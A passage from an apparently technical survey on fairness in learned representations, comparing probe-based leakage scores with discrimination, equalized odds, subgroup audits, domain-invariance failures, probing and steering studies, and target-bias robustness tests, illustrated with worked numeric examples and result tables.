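Adversarial training can still be useful. Attackers did worse after it in all four of Elazar and Goldberg's balanced settings, and accuracy on Y fell by less than three points. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for an engineer who wants less leakage but doesn't need to claim that it is zero.

Fresh probes also correct much of the error in the score. They don't lag behind the encoder as an adversary can, and using several kinds makes it less likely that they all miss the same pattern. For example, *FairSplit* (2026) divides an image representation into a part for S and a part meant to exclude it. On frozen features from the image model CLIP, a linear probe recovered S from the second part with a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 64%, but a network with two hidden layers could recover it in every setting. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of whether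 representations of clinical text reveal patients' recorded race, also uses both linear and nonlinear probes, and adds attackers that see only the model's output.

Sometimes a stronger probe recovers little more information. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to the sensitive part of an image representation, reports that increasing the attackers' depth from three hidden layers to ten raised their accuracy by only about 1%. This is reasonable evidence that depth was not what limited the attackers' accuracy, though a different kind of attacker, or one with more data, might still do better.

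A fresh probe can also become a target if engineers use it to choose between encoders. Elazar and Goldberg's best results in the second table are the lowest leakage measured with the attacker across several settings, so chance probably makes some of them look better than they are. To measure the chosen encoder's leakage, an engineer needs another new probe and data from people not used to train the encoder or to train or test the earlier probes.

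## How a low discrimination score can hide dependence

A better probe can reveal that an identifiability score is misleadingly low, but it doesn't change the discrimination score, which can be low for different reasons.

### One label for everyone

Suppose a quarter of a hospital's patients are over 65. A model gives each of them a 30% risk of admission and gives everyone else a 10% risk. If the hospital predicts admission only when the risk is above 50%, it predicts "no admission" for every patient. It is right 85% of the time, and its discrimination between age groups is 0. But anyone can tell a patient's age group from the risk estimate. If the hospital later offers home visits to everyone whose risk is above 20%, all the older patients and none of the younger ones will get the offer, so the discrimination will be 1.

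Something similar seems to have happened with the Health data, where every classifier appeared to predict "no hospital stay" for everyone. The representations still differed when Louizos and colleagues trained probes to predict age group from them. Logistic regression and a random forest both recovered age information from a variational autoencoder trained without the kernel penalty. With the penalty, only the random forest beat chance, as with Zemel's method. A discrimination score based on counted predictions could not have distinguished any of these representations from one that was independent of age.

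An auditor can catch this by comparing the classifier's accuracy on Y with the accuracy of always guessing the majority label. The averaged score also helps, since it is 0.2 in the hospital example.

A classifier that almost always gives the same answer causes a milder version of the problem. If two groups are the same size and a model flags 1% of people overall, its discrimination score cannot exceed 0.02, even if everyone it flags belongs to one group.

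### Information that a later classifier will use

Suppose H consists of two bits, one recording whether an applicant's file is strong and the other recording gender. If strong files are equally common among men and women, a bank that looks only at the first bit has a discrimination of 0. An employer who uses the same representation to predict who will take parental leave might rely on the gender bit, and its discrimination could be as high as 1. Only the bound from the best possible probe applies to both users.

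Zemel and colleagues tested whether fairness would carry over to a second task. They deleted age from the input of the Adult data and trained their encoder with gender as S and income as Y. They then trained a linear predictor of age on the prototype weights. Compared with a linear predictor trained on the original input, its accuracy was less than 7% lower and its discrimination was more than 97% lower.

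When groups have equal average weights, any linear predictor gives them equal average predictions, so the result for age mostly confirms that the averages still matched on the test data. A linear predictor of almost any other label should have done about as well. This is encouraging for users with linear models, but the experiment doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, such as the random forest that later recovered gender.

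Predictions on a new task can depend on S even when the task's label is unrelated to S. For example, suppose S is whether an object is near the camera and the label is whether it is large. Half of all objects are near, half are large, and the two properties are independent. The representation records only whether an object fills the frame, which happens if it is large or near. The best guess is "large" whenever the object fills the frame. This rule labels every near object "large" but only half of the distant ones, so the discrimination is 0.5.

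Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, looked for this effect in more than 10,000 image representations. Their datasets listed the factors behind each image, such as shape and position, which were independent of each other. They trained over 90,000 classifiers, using each factor in turn as the label and each of the others as S. Their unfairness score is the average total variation distance between a classifier's overall predictions and its predictions at each value of S. For yes-or-no predictions and two equally common values of S, this is half the discrimination score, so the frame example scores 0.25. On five of the seven datasets, unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25.

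Those representations were not trained to hide any factor, so the figures don't measure how much unfairness remains after an attempt at removal. They do show that predictions on a new task can be unfair even when the task's label is independent of the nuisance factor.

### When the threshold moves

Suppose a bank's model gives half the men a 90% chance of repaying and the other half 40%. It gives half the women 60% and the other half 10%.

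| Bank approves anyone above | Men approved | Women approved | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |

An audit at the 50% threshold finds no discrimination. If the bank then tightens or loosens its lending by moving the threshold, the discrimination score rises to 0.5 even though the model hasn't changed. Lenders have reasons to move the threshold, because the best one depends on how much a default costs compared with what a good loan earns.

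The averaged score reveals the problem here, at 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, but it can fail too. If every man has a 60% chance, half the women 90% and the other half 30%, the averages are equal, yet a 50% threshold approves all the men and only half the women. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the counted and averaged gaps can differ by almost 1, and that multiplying the averaged gap by a constant cannot correct this in general. When the counted gap at 50% is zero, the averaged gap is at most 0.5. If p is the share of each group above the threshold, the highest possible group average is p + (1 − p)/2 and the lowest is p/2, a difference of one half.

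A more cautious auditor would report the largest gap at any threshold, which is the Kolmogorov distance between the groups' score distributions. If it is zero, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so any decision rule that uses only the score satisfies demographic parity. This result doesn't depend on one threshold, but it still covers only one score computed from H, and another user could compute a different one.

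### Gaps that cancel across subgroups

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If the four subgroups are equally large, the acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier that accepts all black men and white women, and rejects all black women and white men, can have a discrimination score of 0 for both race and gender. Its score between black men and black women is still 1.

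Probes can fail in the same way. If H is only this accept-or-reject bit, no probe can predict either race or gender from it better than guessing. But H rules out two of the four subgroups for every person, which gives one of the two bits needed to identify the person's subgroup. H is independent of each attribute separately but not of the pair, so an auditor who cares about combinations has to define S as the combination of race and gender.

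Creager and colleagues designed an encoder that gives each sensitive attribute its own coordinate, so that a user can delete the coordinates for whichever combination of attributes matters. Their stated requirements are that the remaining coordinates be independent of each sensitive coordinate, and that the sensitive coordinates be independent of one another. A bit among the remaining coordinates that records whether two attributes differ could meet both requirements. Their training objective is stricter, because it penalises joint dependence, which would rule the bit out. But they estimate that penalty with an adversary, which may miss some of the dependence.

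The problem also occurs in experiments. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, cites cases where common methods, including adversarial training, often satisfied constraints on single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations of attributes.

Biases can also cancel within one group. A lender might weigh a long employment history more heavily for women than for men and savings less heavily, so that the approval rates match. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each decision and training a probe to predict the group from those contributions. In the lending example, the probe could succeed even though the discrimination score was zero. It could also succeed if the lender applied one rule to everyone and women had different savings from men,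 so high probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the lender used different rules for men and women.

### The cost of searching subgroups

With 18 yes-or-no attributes there are 262,144 combinations, and an auditor may also want to check broader groups that merge some of them. Kearns and colleagues measure the violation for a group as

(group's share of the population) × | group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate |.

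For black women in the table, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The measure weights by group size because nobody can reliably estimate the acceptance rate of a tiny group, but the weighting also makes severe treatment of a small group look minor. If a bank accepts half of all applicants and rejects everyone in a group that makes up 1% of them, the violation is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for the worst group is essentially the same problem as training a classifier to predict the decisions from the protected attributes. When half of all people are accepted:

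- A group with violation γ yields a rule that predicts the decisions with accuracy of at least 50% + γ.
- A rule with accuracy 50% + γ yields a group with violation of at least γ/2.

The audit is thus a probe in reverse, since it looks for a rule that predicts Ŷ from S. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best rule for every distribution, even if the auditor considers only groups defined by a conjunction of attributes, such as "black and female and over 60". An audit can therefore miss a subgroup that the model discriminates against, although finding one is good evidence of discrimination.

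Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for subgroups. Ordinary learning methods like this often work well in practice, but linear regression would find nothing in their own example. With four equal subgroups, neither race nor gender has an average effect on the decision, so the regression gives both a coefficient of zero. A search that included the product of race and gender would find the subgroups.

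The method was tested on data about 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes, mostly about race. The task was to predict which communities were in the 30% with the most violent crime. One algorithm repeatedly adjusted the classifier while another searched for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap in false positive rates. The resulting classifiers ranged from an error of about 12% with a violation of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no violation that the search could find. Always predicting "low crime" gives an error of 30%. A violation as small as 0.025 could mean that low-crime communities in one subgroup make up a tenth of the data and have a false positive rate 25 percentage points away from the overall rate.

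Recent work focuses on small samples. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people averages about ten per combination. The standard error of an acceptance rate near 50% within one combination is then about 16 percentage points. Ferrara uses different statistical tests for large and small subgroups, and calculates the smallest gap an audit could detect at each size.

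The discrimination score in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* counts only the part of a gap between a subgroup and everyone else that sampling error can't explain. Suppose a bank approves 30% of a subgroup and 50% of everyone else. If the subgroup has 100 people, a simple 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.11 to 0.29, and the score is the lower end, 0.11. If the subgroup has 20 people, the interval just reaches zero, so the score is 0. This keeps engineers from correcting gaps that are only noise, but it gives small subgroups low scores partly because they are small.

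Skipping sparse subgroups has a different risk. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) points out that a gap on a single attribute can remain even when most subgroups are treated fairly. For example, if most of the sparse subgroups consist of women, an audit that ignores them may miss a gap between women and men. An audit can also miss gaps if it checks only one kind of attribute. *CIFA* (2026), an auditing method for face analysis, combines demographic and contextual attributes to find gaps that neither kind shows alone.

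### When a high score reflects the labels

The discrimination score can also be wrong in the opposite direction, with an accurate model getting a poor score. The table compares four ways of approving loans. The first two use the encoders from the loan example and approve every applicant with H = 1. The third uses a perfect classifier, and the fourth approves everyone.

| Classifier | Correct decisions | Discrimination | Gap among repayers | Gap among defaulters |
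|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder A | 80% | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder B | 74% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Approves everyone | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect classifier has the worst discrimination score, because more of the men repay. Zemel and colleagues recognised this difficulty in 2013, noting that group membership may really correlate with the outcome, for example with success at university. They wanted a more general framework that would not force equal rates or quotas.

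*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, the form of conditional independence that applies to predictions. An auditor can score it with the gaps in the last two columns. The paper also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires a zero gap only among people with the favourable outcome. A perfect classifier satisfies both, so the criteria reward better prediction. Hardt and colleagues also objected that approval rates can be equal even when applicants are chosen carefully in one group and carelessly in another.

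They compared the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as S. They imagined a lender that profits from borrowers whose chance of avoiding default is at least 82%, and calculated the most profitable cut-offs under each criterion:

| Criterion | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

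With the same cut-off for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because the lender could not benefit from the score's greater accuracy for some groups. These results depend on the imagined lender's costs, but they support using conditional measures when the label is trustworthy and the aim is to treat people with the same outcome alike.

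Equalized odds is the wrong replacement for someone who wants H to be independent of S, because encoder A satisfies it and still carries information about gender.

The conditional gaps also share most of the weaknesses of the discrimination score. They are zero for a bank that approves everyone, they describe one classifier at one threshold, and they can hide differences between subgroups that cancel out. For example, if the true labels are independent of race and gender, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute separately.

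Conditional measures also depend on the recorded label. Suppose women repay as often as men, but the bank's records wrongly list some of the women's payments as missed. A classifier that exactly reproduces the records satisfies equalized odds but repeats the error. Hardt and colleagues warn that the label may be biased and don't regard meeting their criterion as proof of fairness.

Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit on any test that uses only the label, the group and the model's score. One lender might score applicants by adding a measure of financial activity to a feature that reveals their group, such as the language spoken at home. Another might use only wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would call the first score profiling and see nothing directly discriminatory in the second. Hardt and colleagues construct distributions for which the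 label, group and score are related in exactly the same way for both lenders. Both scores fail equalized odds, and any other test of this kind must also give the same result for both. Seeing the features doesn't help without knowing what they mean or how they affect repayment, because the same data can fit either account.

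## What a representation holds and how the predictor behaves

Identifiability describes the representation, while discrimination describes the predictions. Researchers often pass from one to the other as if a fact about H settled how the predictor behaves, but there are three separate claims to check. For the loan model they are:

1. Presence: H carries information about gender.
2. Use: the bank's decisions depend on something in H that would change if the applicant's gender did.
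3. Equal reliability: the predictor is as accurate for women as for men.

None of these implies either of the others.

### Present but unused

In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Vasileios Sevetlidis starts with an encoder h and a classifier c, and appends any quantity q(x) to the representation:

- new representation: (h(x), q(x))
- new classifier: c′(u, v) = c(u)

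The new classifier ignores the second entry, so it makes the same prediction as before for every input. Accuracy, discrimination and every other score computed from those predictions stay the same. Suppose the bank uses encoder B, which gives H = 1 to half the men and half the women, and an engineer appends a column for gender. The best probe's accuracy at predicting gender rises from 50% to 100%, but the bank approves the same people.

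In the paper, a fiber is the set of all permitted encoder-classifier pairs that make the same predictions. Under the paper's general criterion, predictions determine a property of the representation only if that property is the same for every pair in the fiber. Invariance fails this test whenever an engineer can append to the representation a column that depends on S.

Suppose the permitted classifiers are restricted to those that give a different output for every value of H. H can then be recovered from the output, so if the predictions are independent of S, H must be too. A bank that approves exactly the applicants with H = 1 meets this condition because H is a single bit and the decision reveals it, but a classifier that turns 512 numbers into a yes or no almost never does.

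Sevetlidis tried the construction on trained image classifiers. For one that named objects in pictures from four domains, a linear probe identified the domain 66.7% of the time from the original representation and 100% of the time after the domain label was added, while accuracy at naming the object stayed at 75.6%. The probe reached 100% because the added numbers encode the domain. But a representation can hold nuisance information without any addition. For example, a linear probe for gender reached an AUC of 0.949 on the representation of a network trained only to detect smiles, although the network's smile predictions do not reveal that the information is there.

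Engineers rarely append unused columns on purpose, so Sevetlidis also compared models that had learned their representations without such columns. The models were trained on the Waterbirds dataset, where Y is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and S is the background (water or land). Sevetlidis ran ordinary training and five other methods ten times each, and selected versions of the other five whose validation performance was close to that of ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The table leaves out adversarial training, which lowered the probe's score by only 0.4 points.

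| Training method | Test accuracy | Probe for background (balanced) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 59.0% |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| Penalty for reacting to image changes | 89.0% | 89.3% | 63.1% |
| Supervised contrastive | 88.8% | 89.3% | 60.0% |

Test accuracies differed by just over one point, but probe scores differed by seven. With the narrow bottleneck, the representation varied in roughly two directions, compared with 36 under ordinary training, but a linear probe still identified the background 82% of the time.

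In the table, the two methods with the lowest probe scores also had the lowest worst-group accuracy. That could be chance, because worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points between runs. Still, there is no sign that removing some of the background information made the predictor more reliable. Unlike adding a column, this experiment can't isolate information that the classifier ignores, because the models' predictions also differed.

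### Independent but unreliable

A predictor can also fail completely for one value of S even when H contains no information about S. Suppose H and S are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (Y = H xor S). A predictor that outputs Ŷ = H is then wrong whenever S = 1.

| S | H | Y | Ŷ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Correct |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Correct |
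| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |

H and S are independent, so every probe scores 50%. Discrimination is zero because Ŷ is 1 half the time for both values of S, but accuracy is 100% when S = 0 and 0% when S = 1.

Suppose H records whether a review contains the word "unpredictable", which is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car's steering. If the word is equally common in film and car reviews, H does not reveal which product a review is about. But a model that learned from film reviews to treat the word as praise will misjudge car reviews that contain it.

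In the coin example, an overall accuracy of 50% would reveal the problem, but overall accuracy would not reveal it if S = 1 were rare. If S = 1 for 5% of examples, H and S can still be independent, and overall accuracy is 95%.

An auditor with labels for both groups can detect the failure by conditioning on Y. Among examples with Y = 1, H is 1 when S = 0 and 0 when S = 1, so a probe that also receives Y recovers S every time. But in domain adaptation, the engineer usually has no labels from the new domain.

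Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, built a continuous version of this failure:

1. Inputs in the old domain lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half.
2. Inputs in the new domain lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half.
3. One simple rule is right in both domains: answer 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5.
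4. An encoder adds 1 to every old input and subtracts 1 from every new one. Both domains now lie evenly between 0 and 1, so the representation is perfectly invariant.
5. At every point between 0 and 1, the two domains now have opposite labels. Any classifier is wrong in exactly one of them, so its two error rates add up to 1.

As the classifier's accuracy in the old domain rises, its accuracy in the new domain falls. The original inputs contained enough information to classify both domains correctly, but the alignment removed it.

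This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues. Besides the error in the old domain and the distance between the domains, their bound has a third term, the smallest total error that any one classifier in the chosen family can achieve across both domains. Here that term is 0 for the original inputs and 1 after alignment. Engineers who minimise only the first two terms can therefore increase the third without noticing. Zhao and colleagues derived another bound, whose third term measures how much the correct label for the same representation differs between the two domains. If the labels never differ, that term is 0 and alignment is a sensible goal, but checking this requires labels from the new domain or an assumption in their place. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the similar point that discarding information to bring domains closer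 can add an error that the engineer can't observe.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that invariance forces some error whenever the label shares differ between domains:

error in old domain + error in new domain ≥ ½ D.

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If half the labels are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, D is about 0.15, so the errors add up to at least 0.07. The argument about approval rates in the loan example gives a much stronger bound, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Both bounds are 0 in the failure above, because the label shares are equal, but the errors still add up to 1.

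They then trained Ganin's adversarial method on four transfers between collections of digit images. Accuracy in the new domain rose quickly within ten iterations, then slowly declined even as accuracy in the old domain kept improving. This fits the theory because the collections contain the digits in different proportions, but ordinary overfitting to the old domain could also contribute.

### What exact independence guarantees

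Exact independence of H and S guarantees demographic parity for every downstream classifier, but two conditions limit this.

An independence guarantee covers only the distribution on which independence holds. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can ensure demographic parity for every classifier built on it under all possible distributions. An encoder designed without access to the population that will use it therefore can't guarantee parity for every such classifier.

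The second is that independence must be exact, which a low probe score does not establish, because a better probe might succeed.

Even exact independence does not establish the other two claims. The coin example shows that reliability can still differ completely between groups. The predictor can also still use the nuisance factor, as does the classifier that accepts only black men and white women. Suppose H is that classifier's decision and the four subgroups are equally large. H is then independent of gender, but changing any applicant's gender, with everything else fixed, would reverse the decision.

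### Leakage and fairness in practice

These examples are artificial, so they don't show whether the two levels are usually correlated in trained models. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared eight training methods on two tasks. One was to predict the sentiment of tweets, with African-American or Standard American English as S. The other was to predict which of 28 professions a short biography described, with gender as S.

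Leakage is their name for identifiability, measured with a neural network on the last hidden layer. For fairness, they took the gap between groups in how often the model correctly identifies each label, combined the gaps as a root mean square, and subtracted the result from 100%. The table shows five of the methods, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: fairness |
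|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.9% | 61.2% | 98.0% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 90.4% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| Resampling the training data (FairBatch) | 88.4% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| Giving S to the predictor (Gate) | 100% | 90.1% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Contrastive training to mix the groups | 54.2% | 88.1% | 76.3% | 84.3% |

Gate supplies S to the model and balances the training data so that the model does not learn the accidental link between S and Y. Its leakage is total by design, yet on both tasks its predictions are about as fair as those of adversarial training. On the tweets, it is also the most accurate of the eight methods. On the biographies, contrastive training has the lowest leakage of any method, but its predictions are slightly less fair than those of ordinary training.

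An imbalance in the training tweets explains much of the improvement on the first task. In the training set, 80% of the tweets in African-American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad, while the test set was balanced. A method could improve fairness by breaking that association, whether or not it removed S from H.

Across methods, Shen and colleagues report correlations between representational and empirical fairness of 0.072 for tweets and −0.222 for biographies. These correlations deserve less weight than the table because they are based on only a handful of methods. The researchers sorted the methods into five groups, fitted a normal distribution to the runs in each group and drew 20,000 points from it, but the extra points add no information. The results for Gate alone are enough to show that fair predictions don't require low leakage.

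The two scores also measure different things. Leakage concerns the marginal relation between H and S, whereas the fairness score compares people with the same label. The theorem about the best probe limits gaps in overall prediction rates, so low leakage need not close the gaps measured here. Shen and colleagues tried a version of contrastive training that mixed the groups separately within each label. It leaked more on both tasks, and its predictions were less fair on the tweets but slightly fairer on the biographies.

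Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion about another property of representations. They show that a language model's associations between protected attributes and loaded terms, such as prestigious job titles, can be independent of how fairly the model performs.

### When a probe finds something else

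A high probe score can also mislead, because the probe may rely on features that are merely correlated with S, such as repayment when more men than women repay. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma prove that a probe may rely on such features even when they don't improve its accuracy.

In an example with four applicants, the first number in H is positive for people who repay, and the second is positive for men.

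| Applicant | H | H after removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Man who repays | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Man who defaults | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Woman who defaults | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman who repays | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second number alone identifies gender perfectly, and repayment is unrelated to gender among these four people. But many linear classifiers end up with the boundary that has the widest margin between the groups. If the probe uses only the second number, the nearest applicants are 1 unit from the boundary. If it adds the two numbers, every man gets 2 and every woman gets −2, so everyone is about 1.41 units away. The probe therefore gives repayment as much weight as gender.

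This affects "amnesic probing", a popular test of whether a model uses a property. As *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes it, researchers erase the property from the representation and conclude that the model was using it if the model's predictions change. In the example, erasing the probe's direction moves two applicants to (0, 0). A classifier that predicts repayment from the first number was right about all four applicants before the erasure, but now it can only guess about those two, so its accuracy drops even though it never used gender.

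Kumar and colleagues found the same thing in trained language models. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of S, so that the classifiers did not rely on S, then repeatedly removed the directions that linear probes for S had found. When S and Y were correlated in the data used for removal, accuracy fell to chance on a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, and below 60% on two Twitter tasks. Under an amnesic test, these drops would have been wrongly taken as evidence that all these classifiers used S.

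They proposed measuring reliance on S from the predictor's errors instead. Take the examples where S and Y do not go together in the usual way, such as women who repay. The spuriousness score is

| 1 − (predictor's accuracy on these examples) / (accuracy of a classifier that does not use S) |.

If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and a predictor is right 60%, the predictor scores 0.25. By this measure, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words in the contradiction task, and made no significant difference on the Twitter tasks.

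Kumar and colleagues also objected to how Elazar and Goldberg judged adversarial training, since a new attacker's success doesn't show that the predictor uses what the attacker found. The objection is sound if the aim is a fair predictor. If the aim is to keep S private or to publish H for others to use, the training has failed whenever H still contains information about S, whether or not the predictor uses it.

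### Changing the representation

Several studies from 2026 test whether a model uses the information in its internal vectors by editing those vectors while it runs and observing the output. Activation patching copies the vectors from one prompt into the processing of another, and steering adds a chosen direction to the vectors or removes it.

A model sometimes appears to use a feature in the same layers where probes detect it best. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied prompts written with language features associated with women or men. Probes detected the features best at layer 5 of 28, and patching layers 0 to 7 changed the output most. This overlap is limited evidence that the model uses the features in those layers, because replacing an early layer's vectors also changes the input to every later layer.

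More often the effect is partial or uneven. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), removing one gender direction at one layer shifted the model's choice between "male" and "female" for all four occupations tested, but the model still chose "female" for 6 of 20 nurse images (30%). Gender information elsewhere in the network could explain these remaining cases. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared edits along probe directions with edits along random directions and directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. These controls are important because a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a model. The expected effects appeared in several models, especially the Llama family, but not consistently across layers.

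Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias that the output doesn't reveal. They averaged a model's internal vectors for sentences by self-described experts and for sentences by novices, and took the difference as an "expertise" direction. Mentioning the user's race or gender shifted the model's position along this direction, while the reading level of its answers hardly changed. (The paper is inconsistent about how firm this is, since one caption describes the race and gender differences as not significant.)

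They then steered three models along the direction as the models judged 111 résumés for an IT job:

| Model | Hired, steered towards "novice" | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered towards "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can affect hiring decisions, so the hidden differences are a reasonable concern. But Fuentes and Mueller chose how strongly to steer, and their experiment doesn't show that the much smaller shifts caused by mentioning race or gender would change a decision.

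Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found that a language model held information it barely used. Researchers sometimes ask language models to answer surveys as if they belonged to a given demographic group. Robbani compared the distances between groups inside the model Mistral-7B with those between the same groups' real answers to American opinion surveys. At the best locations in the model, the two sets of distances correlated at up to 0.63. A probe on one small part of the network came 21–31% closer to the real answers than the model's own answers did.

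But replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Patching had the clearest effect for one of the kinds of group that the model represented least faithfully, and no reliable single-layer effect for the kind it represented best. With only 12 pairs of identities per kind, the patching tests could easily have missed modest effects. This insensitivity to identity is a defect in a simulated survey, where the groups' answers are supposed to differ, though it would be welcome in a loan model.

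## Testing on data where the nuisance factor behaves differently

To test whether a predictor depends on the nuisance factor, an engineer can change how the factor behaves and see whether accuracy drops. Bouvier and colleagues proposed two such tests and compared them with identifiability and discrimination scores on the same models. They concluded that these scores may not reflect a model's robustness. Their results support that conclusion, but not quite for the reason they gave.

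### The reviews and the filter

Bouvier and colleagues used three sets of Amazon reviews (books, electronics and music) and one set of Yelp reviews, with 50 products in each. They labelled reviews with one to three stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. They sampled the reviews so that each product had equal numbers of positive and negative ones, which made the label independent of the product.

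The classifier was a simple text model in the style of fastText. It learns a vector of 20 numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and the representation H of a review is the average of these vectors. The probe was a small neural network with two hidden layers.

They also wanted harder versions of each dataset, in which the text revealed more about the product. To make them, they filtered out the reviews that revealed least:

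1. Split the reviews into ten batches. For each batch, train a classifier on the other nine to predict the product from the text.
2. Score each review by how much reading it reduces uncertainty about the product. "Great, arrived on time" would score close to zero, while a review that mentions Darth Vader would score highly.
3. Mark the lowest-scoring quarter for deletion, but delete equal numbers of positive and negative reviews of each product, so that the label stays independent of the product.
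4. Repeat the process on the remaining reviews, this time marking a third.

| | Yelp | Books | Electronics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews before filtering | 103,000 | 142,000 | 129,000 | 101,000 |
| Reviews after two rounds | 48,000 | 68,000 | 71,000 | 48,000 |
| Information about the product, before | 1.68 | 1.22 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| Information about the product, after | 2.86 | 2.60 | 3.34 | 3.15 |

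The last two rows are estimates of the mutual information between text and product. Bouvier and colleagues don't state the unit. If it is the nat (1.44 bits), which is common in machine learning, the maximum for 50 equally common products is 3.91, so the text of a filtered electronics review is almost enough to identify the product. Besides changing the dependence between text and product, filtering halves the data and probably favours longer reviews.

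### Generalization under target bias

In the first test, the engineer trains the model on data where the label (the "target") is linked to the product, then tests it on data where the link is gone. The strength of the link, β, is the share of each product's training reviews that have that product's usual label. Bouvier and colleagues varied it from 0.6 to 1.0. The training and test data have the same mix of products and, for a given product and label, the same kinds of review.

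To build the training set, they paired the products at random. In each pair, one product gets mostly positive reviews and the other mostly negative ones, so the two labels remain equally common overall. Here is an invented pair of films with β = 0.8, where each film has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews available for training:

| | Training | Test with the link | Test without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
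| Film A, positive | 400 | 160 | 100 |
| Film A, negative | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Film B, positive | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Film B, negative | 400 | 160 | 100 |

(Taken literally, the published pseudocode would give the second film no positive reviews at all, but the formula in the main text makes the intention clear.)

Suppose the trained model correctly classifies 95% of the reviews that have their film's usual label and 75% of the others. It is then correct on 364 of the 400 linked test reviews (91%) and 340 of the 400 unlinked ones (85%). The score, called generalization under target bias, is the second accuracy as a percentage of the first: 85 / 91 = 93.4%. A model that predicted the film's usual label whatever the reviewer's opinion would score 50 / 80 = 62.5%.

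In the experiments, this score fell as β rose and as filtering made the text more revealing. Bouvier and colleagues thought it should fall, because both changes make the problem harder.

### How the older scores behaved

Discrimination rose with β, but a perfect classifier's score also rises with β, since it equals 2β − 1 (0.6 in the film example). Bouvier and colleagues also reported the ratio of the two scores, which rose as the text became more revealing but fell as β rose. They found it counter-intuitive that the ratio moved in opposite directions.

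A short calculation explains them. Let a be the accuracy on the test without the link, and suppose the model is right about a share a + δ of the reviews with their film's usual label and a − δ of the others. The gap δ measures how much the film's reputation sways the model. If the two films mirror each other, then

discrimination / (2β − 1) = (2a − 1) + 2δ / (2β − 1).

In the example, this is 0.7 + 0.2 / 0.6 = 1.03. A stronger link makes the last denominator larger, so the ratio can fall even while δ grows. The next two models are invented:

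| | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on reviews with the film's usual label | 93% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the other reviews | 83% | 65% |
| Discrimination / (2β − 1) | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| Generalization under target bias | 98.9% | 87.0% |

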